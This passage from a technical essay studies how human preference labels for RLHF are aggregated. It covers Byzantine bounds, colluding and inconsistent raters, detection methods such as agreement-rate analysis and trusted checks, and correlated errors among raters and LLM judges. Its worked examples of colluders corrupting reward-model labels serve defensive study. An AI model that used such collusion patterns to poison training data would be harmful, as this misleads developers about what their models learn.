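times the minimum. The proof needs only two answers, so it applies to ordinary comparisons as well. Suppose 100 raters, 10 of them faulty, split 50–50. The honest raters might favour A by 50 to 40 or B by 50 to 40, and the reports look the same either way. If the collector guesses wrong, it overrules 50 honest raters when it could have overruled 40, a ratio of 1.25. With 30 faulty raters, it might overrule 50 when it could have overruled 20, a ratio of 2.5. As $t$ approaches $n/3$, the ratio approaches 3.

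A single collector can match this bound by computing the Kemeny median of all the rankings it receives, which for two answers is a majority vote. The network version takes $t+3$ rounds. Computing the median is NP-hard as the number of answers grows, but four answers have only 24 possible orders. Faulty raters can do the most damage by submitting the reverse of the honest median. Other rankings often do as much damage, so the collector can't easily identify the faulty raters.

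### What is a label evidence of?

Under the Kemeny median, every honest rater who is overruled counts against the result. Whether this makes sense depends on why the developer asked raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for them. Raters can extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The evidence can be about facts or a community's views, and Coyne treats these differently.

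| Raters' role | What makes a label right | What honest disagreement means | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developers would have chosen it | Some raters misjudged what the developers want | Usually one winning answer, which developers may overrule |
| Evidence about facts | It is true | Some raters are wrong | Usually one winning answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | It reflects those views | The community is divided | Keep the percentages |
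| Authority | A representative group chose it | There is a dispute to settle | A fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

Validity conditions define an acceptable decision using only the honest participants' inputs. This works when raters have authority over the answer or when their ratings are evidence of a community's views. It works poorly when raters are extending the company's policy, since honest raters can unanimously misunderstand it, or when they are judging facts, since they can all be mistaken.

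Which quality checks make sense also depends on the raters' role. Gold questions written by the developers are a natural test when raters are supposed to extend the developers' own judgment. If raters are supposed to represent the public, screening them with the same questions removes people for holding views the developers don't share. Scores for agreement between raters have a similar problem, because a representative group may disagree for good reason.

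Coyne finds all of these roles in published work, often mixed together. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, which is extension, and they screened raters accordingly. Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping for the wisdom of the crowd, which is closer to evidence. Many instructions don't specify a role. OpenAI's raters had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that they could tell whether to judge by company policy, their own views or community standards. That may partly explain why agreement is often low. If so, some raters who seem to disagree are answering different questions, and no way of counting votes could resolve that.

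Authority is the hardest role to justify with current data. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no authority, and that a group could have it only if it were a random or representative sample and the developer had agreed to respect its decisions. A contractor's pool of raters is rarely such a sample, and when a comparison has only one label, no group made the decision.

### Raters without a settled opinion

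Every condition so far assumes that an honest participant has an input to protect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many labels don't reflect a real preference. In the PRISM dataset, one rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by an offer of help.

One paper compared scores that the same person gave to identical or very similar material, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs in PRISM and on 36.7% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people judged how harmful various prompts were. These numbers measure how often people disagree with themselves, not with each other. They also depend on which pairs are counted. Across all raters, the paper's main figure for PRISM is 19.9%, while an appendix check with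 far more pairs gives about 55%.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged why raters had scored exactly the same material inconsistently in 44 PRISM cases. They attributed 25 to the absence of any real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Scores also varied with wording. In PluriHarms, a rater scored one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a rephrased version at 0. On prompts that meant the same thing, 16.7% of score pairs differed by more than 30 points, though this figure rests on three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to be equivalent.

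Their most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that rater's scores. Raters with below-median variation judged prompts to be 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. A simulation in the appendix drew five raters per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the raters came only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half.

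This shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. The measure treats varied scores within a theme as inconsistency, even when they vary because the rater sees a big difference between a mild and a severe prompt about self-harm. The filter may therefore remove some discerning or lenient raters along with the unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

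Inconsistency varied smoothly from rater to rater, with no separate cluster of bad ones, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it. This less dramatic finding may matter more for the Byzantine analogy, because Byzantine theorems need a count of faulty participants and these data have no natural cutoff for calling a rater faulty. Someone who sincerely answers 10 today and 100 tomorrow is an honest rater, but a rule that preserves today's answer keeps very little information about that rater's judgment.

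Collectors can at least measure the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5–8% of their items twice. At 5%, this would add $250 to a $5,000 job. Repeats would expose people who click at random, but not someone who consistently misreads "helpful" in the same way or a dishonest rater who gives the same false answer both times.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Much of this difficulty disappears when a question has a definite answer. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot has given the correct dosage of a medicine. If honest raters disagree about that, some of them are wrong, and a pharmacist or a reference book can settle which. The collector can write gold questions without imposing its own taste, and it can weight raters by their record. It can also require its decisions to be true, which is a higher standard than any validity condition. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that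 many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, on which people's preferences are probably stable.

This is a good reply for part of the work, though that part may be shrinking. The easier an answer is to check, the less a developer needs a crowd to vote on it, and where a program can check it, developers already train directly on the result. Ghafouri and colleagues note that human preferences remain central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation, but accept that preference data may matter less as developers rely more on rewards that can be checked.

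A checkable fact doesn't always settle which label is right. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne argues that the public should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on it or declines to answer. Even when the question is about a dose of medicine, a rater who compares two replies weighs accuracy against tone, length and caution, then records a single choice. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. A collector could then take a majority vote on whether the dose is right, record the percentage of raters who find the wording offensive, and let the developers decide how cheerful the reply should be.

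## How many colluding raters can label aggregation withstand?

Suppose a collector asks 11 raters whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medicine. If each rater is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98.8% of the time. But suppose three of the raters agree to give the wrong answer. The majority is then right only if at least six of the eight honest raters are, which happens 79.7% of the time. Although fewer than a third of the raters are colluding, the collector would do slightly better by asking one honest rater.

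| Colluders among the 11 raters | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 96.7% |
| 2 | 91.4% |
| 3 | 79.7% |
| 4 | 57.7% |
| 5 | 26.2% |

This doesn't contradict the Byzantine theorems. Their one-half limit allows five faulty raters out of 11, but strong validity protects only answers on which the honest raters are unanimous. Eight raters who are each right 80% of the time will all be right on only 17% of questions, and every honest mistake adds a vote to the colluders' side. Carelessness does much less damage than collusion. If the three had guessed at random, the majority would still be right 94.9% of the time.

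In a very large crowd, majority vote works as long as more than half of all the labels are right. If honest raters are right with probability $p$ and everyone else lies, the share of liars has to stay below

$$1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

The limit on the share of colluding raters is 37.5% when honest raters are right 80% of the time, and about 17% when they are right 60% of the time. At 75% accuracy the limit is exactly one third, which matches the Byzantine fault tolerance limit only by coincidence.

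### Weighting raters by their record

According to Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, majority vote is the most common way to combine labels. They prove that no other rule does better on yes-or-no questions if the raters are honest and all have the same error rate, and if the share of questions whose true answer is yes lies between the error rate and one minus the error rate. With a 20% error rate, that range is 20% to 80%. A collector who asks which of two replies is better can meet this condition by shuffling the order of the replies.

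When some raters are more accurate than others, a weighted vote is better. If rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives each rater the weight

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and picks the answer with the larger total. This is log-odds weighting. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five of the second even if all five disagree with them. Someone who guesses gets zero. Someone who is right only 20% of the time gets a negative weight, which means that the collector treats their yes as evidence for no. A rater who always lies is therefore as useful as one who is always right, once the collector knows about it.

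Usually the collector has to estimate these probabilities. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard model in 1979. In their model, each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each label for each true answer. A rater might recognise 95% of correct doses but only 60% of wrong ones. These probabilities are the same on every question, and given the true answer, raters err independently. The one-coin model is a special case in which each rater has a single accuracy, whatever the true answer is. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) explains that the name comes from the idea of a rater flipping one coin to decide on a label. To fit either model, the collector can start from the majority vote, score each rater against it, recompute the answers using those scores, and repeat until the results settle.

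Label aggregation needs a fair number of labels per rater to withstand collusion. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) simulated 100 raters and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with up to half of the raters adversarial. When each rater labelled only 2 or 10 questions, the Dawid–Skene model did little better than chance.

The larger problem is that the model treats labels as independent given the true answer, which rules out collusion. Research on aggregation still commonly makes this assumption, and *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) is one example. Suppose the three colluders answer 90% of questions correctly and lie together on the other 10%. Their records are better than the honest raters', so each colluder gets a weight of 2.20 while each honest rater gets 1.39. When the colluders lie, at least seven of the eight honest raters have to be right to outvote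 them, which happens only 50.3% of the time. On those questions, the weighting that is optimal for independent raters does much worse than a plain majority vote.

Some definitions of an adversary would also not cover these three colluders. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) classes raters as competent if their accuracy is above one half by some margin, and as adversarial if it is below one half by some margin. The colluders are 90% accurate, so they would count as competent.

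### Finding colluders by how often raters agree

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, let almost half of the raters collude in any way they like. The collector can't observe errors directly, but it can count how often two raters give the same label. Let $\varepsilon_j(x)$ be the probability that rater $j$ gets question $x$ wrong, and let $\varepsilon_j$ be its average over all questions. Then

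$$\Pr(j \text{ and } k \text{ agree}) = 1 - \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_k + 2\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\varepsilon_j(x), \varepsilon_k(x)\big).$$

Without the covariance term, the expression gives how often two independent raters would agree, which is 68% for two honest raters who are each wrong 20% of the time. The covariance is positive if two raters tend to err on the same questions, and zero if either follows the one-coin model, because that rater's probability of error never varies. Two of the colluders above always agree. The first four terms give 82% for them, and their covariance of 0.09 adds the other 18 points.

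If the covariances are zero, three raters are enough to work out everyone's error rate. Writing $s_j = 1 - 2\varepsilon_j$, the formula becomes

$$s_j s_k = 2\Pr(j \text{ and } k \text{ agree}) - 1.$$

Three honest raters who agree 68% of the time have $s_j s_k = 0.36$ for each pair, so $s_j = 0.6$ and each is wrong 20% of the time. (They could also all be wrong 80% of the time, but the collector assumes that honest raters are better than chance.) The same calculation gives $s_j = 1$ for the three colluders, as if they never made a mistake, so the collector has to find out which raters it can safely use in it.

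Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that a collector can recover the error rates of all $n$ raters from how often they agree with one another, if at least $n/2 + 2$ of them follow the one-coin model and have error rates below one half. The collector looks for error rates and covariances that match all the agreement rates, with at least $n/2 + 2$ raters whose error rates are below one half and whose errors are uncorrelated with anyone else's. Only one solution can exist, for a reason that resembles quorum intersection. If there were two, their groups of $n/2 + 2$ raters would share at least four members. Those four would be uncorrelated with everyone in both solutions, so their agreement rates with one another would determine their error rates, and their agreement rates with the other raters would determine the others' error rates.

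The condition requires eight honest raters out of 11, which the example just meets, and 52 out of 100. If the collector in the example identifies the three colluders and drops them, the majority of the remaining eight is right 96.7% of the time, with ties settled by a coin flip.

However, the guarantee needs very accurate agreement rates. If each rate is off by at most $\beta$, the estimated error rates are off by at most a constant times $\beta^{1/4}$. With 11 raters, Kleindessner and Awasthi's bound would require every pair to share about 420 million questions just to bring $\beta^{1/4}$ down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. That is the worst case, and their method seems to need far fewer shared questions in practice. In experiments on synthetic and real data, they found it clearly more accurate than majority voting and several earlier methods when adversaries were present. On the real data,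 they set minimums of just ten and three shared questions for the pairs of raters they used. But the rival methods weren't designed for so many colluders, so they were fairly easy to beat.

Kleindessner and Awasthi also show that when exactly half of the raters are honest, agreement rates aren't enough to tell which half that is. Suppose the honest raters are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. The others are each wrong 30% of the time, with a covariance of 0.12 between any two of them. (They might lie together on about 20% of questions and err independently on 13% of the rest.) Two raters from the same half agree 82% of the time, and two from different halves agree 66% of the time. These agreement rates would be the same if the halves swapped roles.

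### When most raters have no questions in common

The theorem works best when nearly every rater labels nearly every question, which would be unusual in a pool of thousands. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) drops this requirement by adapting resilient consensus, a family of distributed computing protocols in which each node repeatedly discards its neighbours' most extreme values and averages the rest. The algorithm treats two raters as neighbours if they labelled enough of the same questions. Each neighbour's agreement with a rater yields one estimate of that rater's skill, $s_j$. The algorithm discards the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest estimates, averages the rest and repeats.

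If no rater has more than $F$ colluding neighbours, the algorithm recovers the honest raters' skills exactly when the network is $(2F+1)$-robust. This means that for any two separate groups of raters, at least one group contains somebody with $2F+1$ neighbours outside it. The condition is about who shares questions with whom, and a collector can influence that by assigning questions at random. The share of colluders that the algorithm can then tolerate is roughly

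$$\frac{1}{2\ln\ln n},$$

which falls as the pool grows, though extremely slowly. For 6,400 raters, about the size of the pool that Wang and colleagues used, the formula gives 23%. For 10 billion, more than the population of the Earth, it gives 16%.

Ma and Olshevsky also inserted adversarial raters into 17 public datasets, and their algorithm did best on 16 of them. On some of the larger datasets, it tolerated nearly half of the raters being corrupt. Without the inserted adversaries, other methods were more accurate on some of the datasets.

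An honest majority in the whole pool doesn't protect every question. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) proves that $k$ colluders can make themselves indistinguishable from $k$ honest raters, even if the honest raters never make mistakes. On some questions, no aggregation method can then do better than guessing. The number of affected questions depends on which honest raters labelled which questions, and those with few honest labels are the most exposed.

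Real crowds also contain raters who don't fit the one-coin model and aren't clever saboteurs. Some label the first few questions accurately and the rest at random, or answer yes to everything because yes is usually right. Jagabathula and colleagues penalise raters for conflicts with others, most heavily when few people share their answer. On five real datasets, removing up to ten raters with the worst scores improved the accuracy of standard aggregation methods by 9.8% on average. This is encouraging for questions with a true answer, but for subjective questions Jagabathula and colleagues define the right answer as the majority's opinion, so their filter could remove honest dissenters.

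If the collector has only a single question and no record of past answers, it can't estimate any rater's reliability. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) studies this case for raters who all have the same accuracy but may make correlated errors. If up to $k$ raters collude, the collector should drop $k$ labels from each side and report the share of yes votes among the rest as the probability that the answer is yes. With seven yes votes, four no votes and up to three colluders, it would keep four yes votes and one no vote, and report 80%. Guo and Kong prove that, if the share of colluders is small enough and loss is the absolute error, this rule minimises the worst-case extra loss compared with someone who knows which raters are honest and how their errors are correlated.

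### What if most raters are dishonest?

Once honest raters are a minority, colluders can imitate them. Suppose 40 of 100 raters are honest and score a large set of replies. Another 40 privately agree on a reshuffling of the replies, and score each reply as an honest rater would score the one that took its place. They are as harsh and as error-prone as the honest raters. The collector sees two equally consistent groups of the same size, and nothing in the labels shows which is honest. This symmetry argument, from *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016), applies to every aggregation method, whereas Kleindessner and Awasthi's example covers only methods based on pairwise agreement.

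The collector can break the symmetry by rating a few replies itself. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that a share $\alpha$ of the raters is reliable, which may be well under one half, and that the others can collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Reliable raters may be stricter or more generous than the collector, but on average they must rank replies in roughly the same order as the collector does. Their errors must also be independent, which may not be true of real raters.

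The method groups raters whose ratings are similar. Reliable raters broadly agree with one another, so if they make up a share $\alpha$ of the pool, they should form one group of that size. The pool can contain at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups that large, so if 20% of raters are reliable, the collector has at most five candidates. The collector then rates some randomly chosen replies itself and keeps the group whose ratings best match its own.

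In practice, two raters may not have rated any of the same replies, so the collector can't compare them directly. The algorithm fills in the missing ratings so that many rows of the table are nearly the same, as reliable raters' rows should be. It also limits how many replies each rater can give top marks. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to half of the replies would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to only a tenth.

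Suppose there are as many replies as raters, and the collector wants to select the best share $\beta$ of the replies, with an average quality at most $\epsilon$ below that of the true best (on a scale from 0 to 1). With constants omitted, Steinhardt and colleagues prove that this takes about

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\epsilon^4} \text{ ratings per rater} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\ln\big(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)\big)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2} \text{ ratings by the collector.}$$

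Neither number depends on how many raters there are. The table sets $\beta = 0.5$ and treats the omitted constants as 1, so it shows how the workload grows but not its actual size.

| Reliable raters | Allowed loss of quality, $\epsilon$ | Ratings per rater | Ratings by the collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | about 20,000 | about 160 |
| 40% | 0.1 | about 310,000 | about 780 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 2.5 million | about 920 |

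The collector's share of the work is manageable, and Steinhardt and colleagues show that it is close to the minimum. The raters' share is far too much for people who spend several minutes on each comparison. Steinhardt and colleagues think their bound on the raters' work can probably be improved, and others have since found different trade-offs.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, keep each rater's workload tiny. If every rater judges $r$ random yes-or-no items, and honest raters err independently with probability $p$, the collector can recover nearly all the answers whenever the honest share is above

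$$\frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

If each rater labels $r = 10$ items and honest raters make no mistakes, any share of honest raters above one in 1,024 is enough. If honest raters are right 80% of the time, the threshold rises to about one in 110. At the threshold, the dishonest raters can make every pattern of answers equally common, so the data contain no information. But the result requires more than $n^r$ raters for $n$ items, which is more than $10^{30}$ people for 1,000 items. The collector's share of the work doesn't grow with $n$, although for the fast version of the algorithm it includes a factor of $2^{2r}$, about a million when $r$ is 10.

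### A small source of truth

In both results, a few trusted answers replace an honest majority. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) generalizes this approach. Even when most of the data may be false, an algorithm can often produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate. This works because false data that resemble the honest data can't shift the result far, while false data that look very different form a separate cluster. The collector then uses verified data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues estimate that the number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

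Suppose there are two candidate answer keys, one from honest raters and one from colluders, and they differ on 10% of questions. If the collector checks questions at random, it needs to check about 30 to have a 95% chance of finding one where the keys differ. If they differ on 1% of questions, it needs about 300. The collector needs far fewer checks if it looks only at questions where the keys conflict, since a single correct check could identify the honest raters' key. This assumes the collector has already separated the two groups.

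Separating colluders from honest raters is hard when the colluders rarely lie. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, sort raters into two groups by their patterns of agreement, then check which group contains a rater known to be honest. In simulations with 60 raters and 5,000 questions, colluders gave the same wrong answer to half of the questions. With one trusted rater, the method outperformed the alternatives for most shares of colluders, including many above 50%. When colluders imitated honest raters on most questions and lied on only a few, the algorithm put everybody into one group and detected no colluders. The paper does not prove when the method works, so the evidence is limited to the attacks it tested.

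More recent theory has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) considers a crowd in which most raters may be adversarial and the honest ones make mistakes at rates that vary by question. With limited access to a trusted source that is always right, the collector can still learn a rule for classifying new items, and it needs far fewer labels if it can also ask raters to compare two items. The best possible trade-off between trusted and untrusted data is still unclear. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms returned a list of candidates so rough that even the best one could be far from the true mean.

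Unlike the nodes in a Byzantine protocol, a developer can look up some true answers, either after the labels come in, as Steinhardt and colleagues propose, or beforehand for gold questions. But those answers help only if they cover the questions that colluders attack. If the colluders lie only about obscure drug interactions, and the developer's staff can check only answers about common painkillers, the trusted ratings would fit the colluders and the honest raters equally well, and the developer would again need an honest majority.

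## What if honest raters make the same mistakes?

Suppose 11 honest raters all learned the same outdated dose of a medicine. When a chatbot recommends that dose, they all label the reply correct. Strong validity then requires the collector to accept the wrong label, because the honest raters are unanimous. A limit on the number of faulty raters doesn't help, since none of these raters is faulty.

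Counting faults makes sense when participants fail separately, because many failures at once are then unlikely. But honest mistakes often have a common cause. One unclear sentence in the instructions can mislead everyone who reads it. A whole team may be tired after a night shift, or share a culture in which a blunt reply sounds rude. Several raters may ask the same chatbot for help. In an RLHF example from *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026), one reviewer after another favours an answer because it is longer or comes first. According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), independence is plausible when errors come from "pure mistakes or inattention" and not from biases related to the content.

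### How many independent raters is a crowd worth?

Let $e_i$ be 1 if rater $i$ gets a question wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose each $e_i$ has variance $v$, and the errors of any two raters have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error among $n$ raters is then

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\Big) = \frac{nv + n(n-1)\rho v}{n^2} = \frac{v}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

With $m$ independent raters, the variance would be $v/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of independent raters:

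$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation $\rho$ between raters' errors is 0.3, the effective number of independent raters is 2.75 for a group of 11 and 3.26 for a group of 100. It stays below $1/\rho$, about 3.3, however many raters the collector hires.

The formula describes how precise an average is, not how often the majority is right. The classic result on majority accuracy is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises it, if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

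The table shows what can happen without independence. In every row, each rater is right 80% of the time overall. The second and third rows both have a correlation of 0.3, which arises only because some questions are harder than others.

| Questions | Majority of 3 raters | Majority of 11 raters | Majority of a huge crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 89.6% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 7% fool everyone; raters are right 86% of the time on the rest | 88.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
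| On 23%, raters are right 40% of the time; on the rest, 92% | 83.6% | 82.6% | 76.9% |

In the last row, a huge crowd does worse than a single rater. Most raters get the hard questions wrong, so adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely on those questions. This happens even though the raters don't talk to each other or copy anything.

Later versions of the theorem allow some dependence between voters. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes versions by Ladha and Pivato that limit the average correlation or covariance. The variance formula shows why such a limit can work. If the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows, the share of correct votes settles near the raters' average accuracy, which is above one half. The share may not settle there if the correlation stays at 0.3.

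### Programs that failed together

Computer scientists encountered the same problem when they tried to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

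Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 that would be expected from their individual failure rates if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Common faults appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is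 useless.

### How strongly are raters' errors correlated?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reports that nobody has directly measured the correlation for RLHF raters. The nearest figures come from other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used datasets in which 100 people had answered each question, mostly about whether one sentence follows from another. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16.

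That figure is probably too low. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority's answer among the same 100 people, so a mistake most of them made counts as correct. The calculation also drew labels from pooled totals instead of following individuals, so it couldn't show whether particular raters tend to err together.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which people working without AI were individually right 67.8% of the time. Combining their answers into simulated committees raised accuracy to 70.5%, less than the 75.6% predicted if their errors had been independent.

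Language models are more alike. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on the same questions and found an average error correlation of 0.33 to 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. On one dataset, their majority was right 72% of the time, while nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of questions. On pairwise preferences, the task closest to RLHF, the correlation was 0.44. The Dawid–Skene method, which weights raters by their estimated reliability, helped slightly on one dataset and made things slightly worse on another. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same kind of measure and found that a panel of 32 models was worth only about two votes.

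Better models don't necessarily solve this. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model infer what a teammate in a game was trying to do. The error rate fell from 32% with GPT-5.4-mini to 11% with the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. So when a given copy of the stronger model was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times in five.

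### When raters use the same chatbot

This matters for human labels too, because raters who consult a chatbot repeat its mistakes. Suppose each rater copies a chatbot on a random share $c$ of questions and otherwise judges alone, and that the chatbot and the raters are equally accurate. Two raters' errors are then linked only when both copy, so their correlation is $c^2$. If raters copy on half the questions, the correlation is 0.25, and no crowd is worth more than four independent raters.

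Copying has a sharper effect on a majority vote. If raters copy the chatbot's answer half the time and are right 80% of the time when they judge for themselves ($p = 0.8$), only 40% of them give the right answer when the chatbot is wrong, so a large crowd's majority is wrong whenever the chatbot is. To avoid this, raters must copy less than $1 - 1/(2p)$ of the time, or 37.5% here. The same limit applies to the share of colluding raters, because honest people who copy a wrong answer affect the vote in the same way as liars who agreed on it beforehand.

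*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this kind of influence with 410 raters, who chose themes for excerpts from community conversations. A majority of five raters chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested when they couldn't see the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could. The share of suggestions that all five raters chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. Raters weren't any faster with suggestions. They failed comprehension questions about as often with or without suggestions, so those questions would not have exposed the influence.

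The experiment shows that agreement between raters can rise sharply without the collector learning anything new about the answers. It doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, because the themes are partly a matter of interpretation. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) takes a simple precaution by revealing the model's answer only after raters have recorded their own.

In the cancer experiment, however, AI assistance during the task roughly halved a score of how often people made the same errors, and combining their diagnoses then helped more. Perhaps the AI corrected mistakes that people tend to share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found no clear sign that models had shifted a community of forecasters towards the models' errors. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one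 it estimated. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, and raters on an unfamiliar topic may be quicker to defer to AI.

### Tired or distressed raters

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (September 2026), a paper on raters' working conditions, proposes that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction $f$ of labels come from such raters, and strain raises their probability of choosing a validating reply by $\delta$, the probability across all labels rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a reply that would have won half of its comparisons wins 53%. A reward model that fits this win rate exactly adds 0.12 to the reply's lead. With $\tau = 0.5$, as in the earlier example, training then multiplies the odds of that reply by about 1.27.

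This shift would occur even if every rater erred independently, because all the errors lean the same way. If the errors are also correlated, the collector has less information than it thinks. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

All of these values are illustrative, including $f$, $\delta$, the correlation and the group sizes. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material, and it is unclear how often people who compare chatbot replies work under similar conditions. The hypothesis predicts, for example, that a rater's preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing content, but only the companies that hold the raters' records can test this prediction.

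### Do diverse raters restore independence?

The collector could make raters' mistakes more independent by hiring people from different places, through different contractors. The formula suggests that if the same 1,000 raters worked in 50 separate groups of 20, they would be worth about 345 independent raters instead of 48.

However, that assumes raters in different groups are uncorrelated. If their correlation is just 0.02, perhaps because they all read the same instructions, the 1,000 raters count as only 44 independent ones. In a large crowd, a weak influence on everyone matters more than a strong one within each team. For a panel of 11, diversity is more valuable, since cutting the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 doubles the effective number of independent raters from 2.75 to 5.5.

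Different origins don't guarantee different errors, though. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written at two universities had the same faults. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and still 0.39 between models from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number to 1.93.

Selecting raters by how much their errors overlap seems to work better. Li and colleagues replaced up to two members of small model panels with weaker but less redundant models. This raised one measure of the panels' effective size by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy, but it required a large set of human labels for comparison. Mixing people and models also looks promising. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake legal evidence, correctness on each image had a correlation of 0.66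 to 0.84 between models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model.

A diverse pool of raters can't fix an error that comes from the task itself. If the instructions tell raters to reward confident answers over correct ones, raters in Nairobi and Manila will follow the same bad instruction. And when labels are meant to record a community's views, adding raters from outside it changes what the labels measure.

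### What the labels can reveal

A collector can detect some shared biases by comparing labels collected under different conditions. If it shuffles the order of the replies and raters still choose the first one 55% of the time, they are favouring the first position. With rater names and timestamps, it can check whether a rater's labels drift during a shift or change suddenly after new instructions. A gap between two contractors' labels shows that their raters differ, but not which group is right. Kleindessner and Awasthi's method can find raters who err together, but only if more than half of the raters err independently.

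An error that every reviewer shares doesn't show up as disagreement. Suppose unbiased reviewers approve a right label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the label is right by four, so five in a row turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. But if the reviewers share a bias towards longer answers, they might approve a wrong label 80% of the time too. Biased reviewers are then as likely to give five approvals to a wrong label as unbiased reviewers are to a right one, and asking more such reviewers can't show which has happened.

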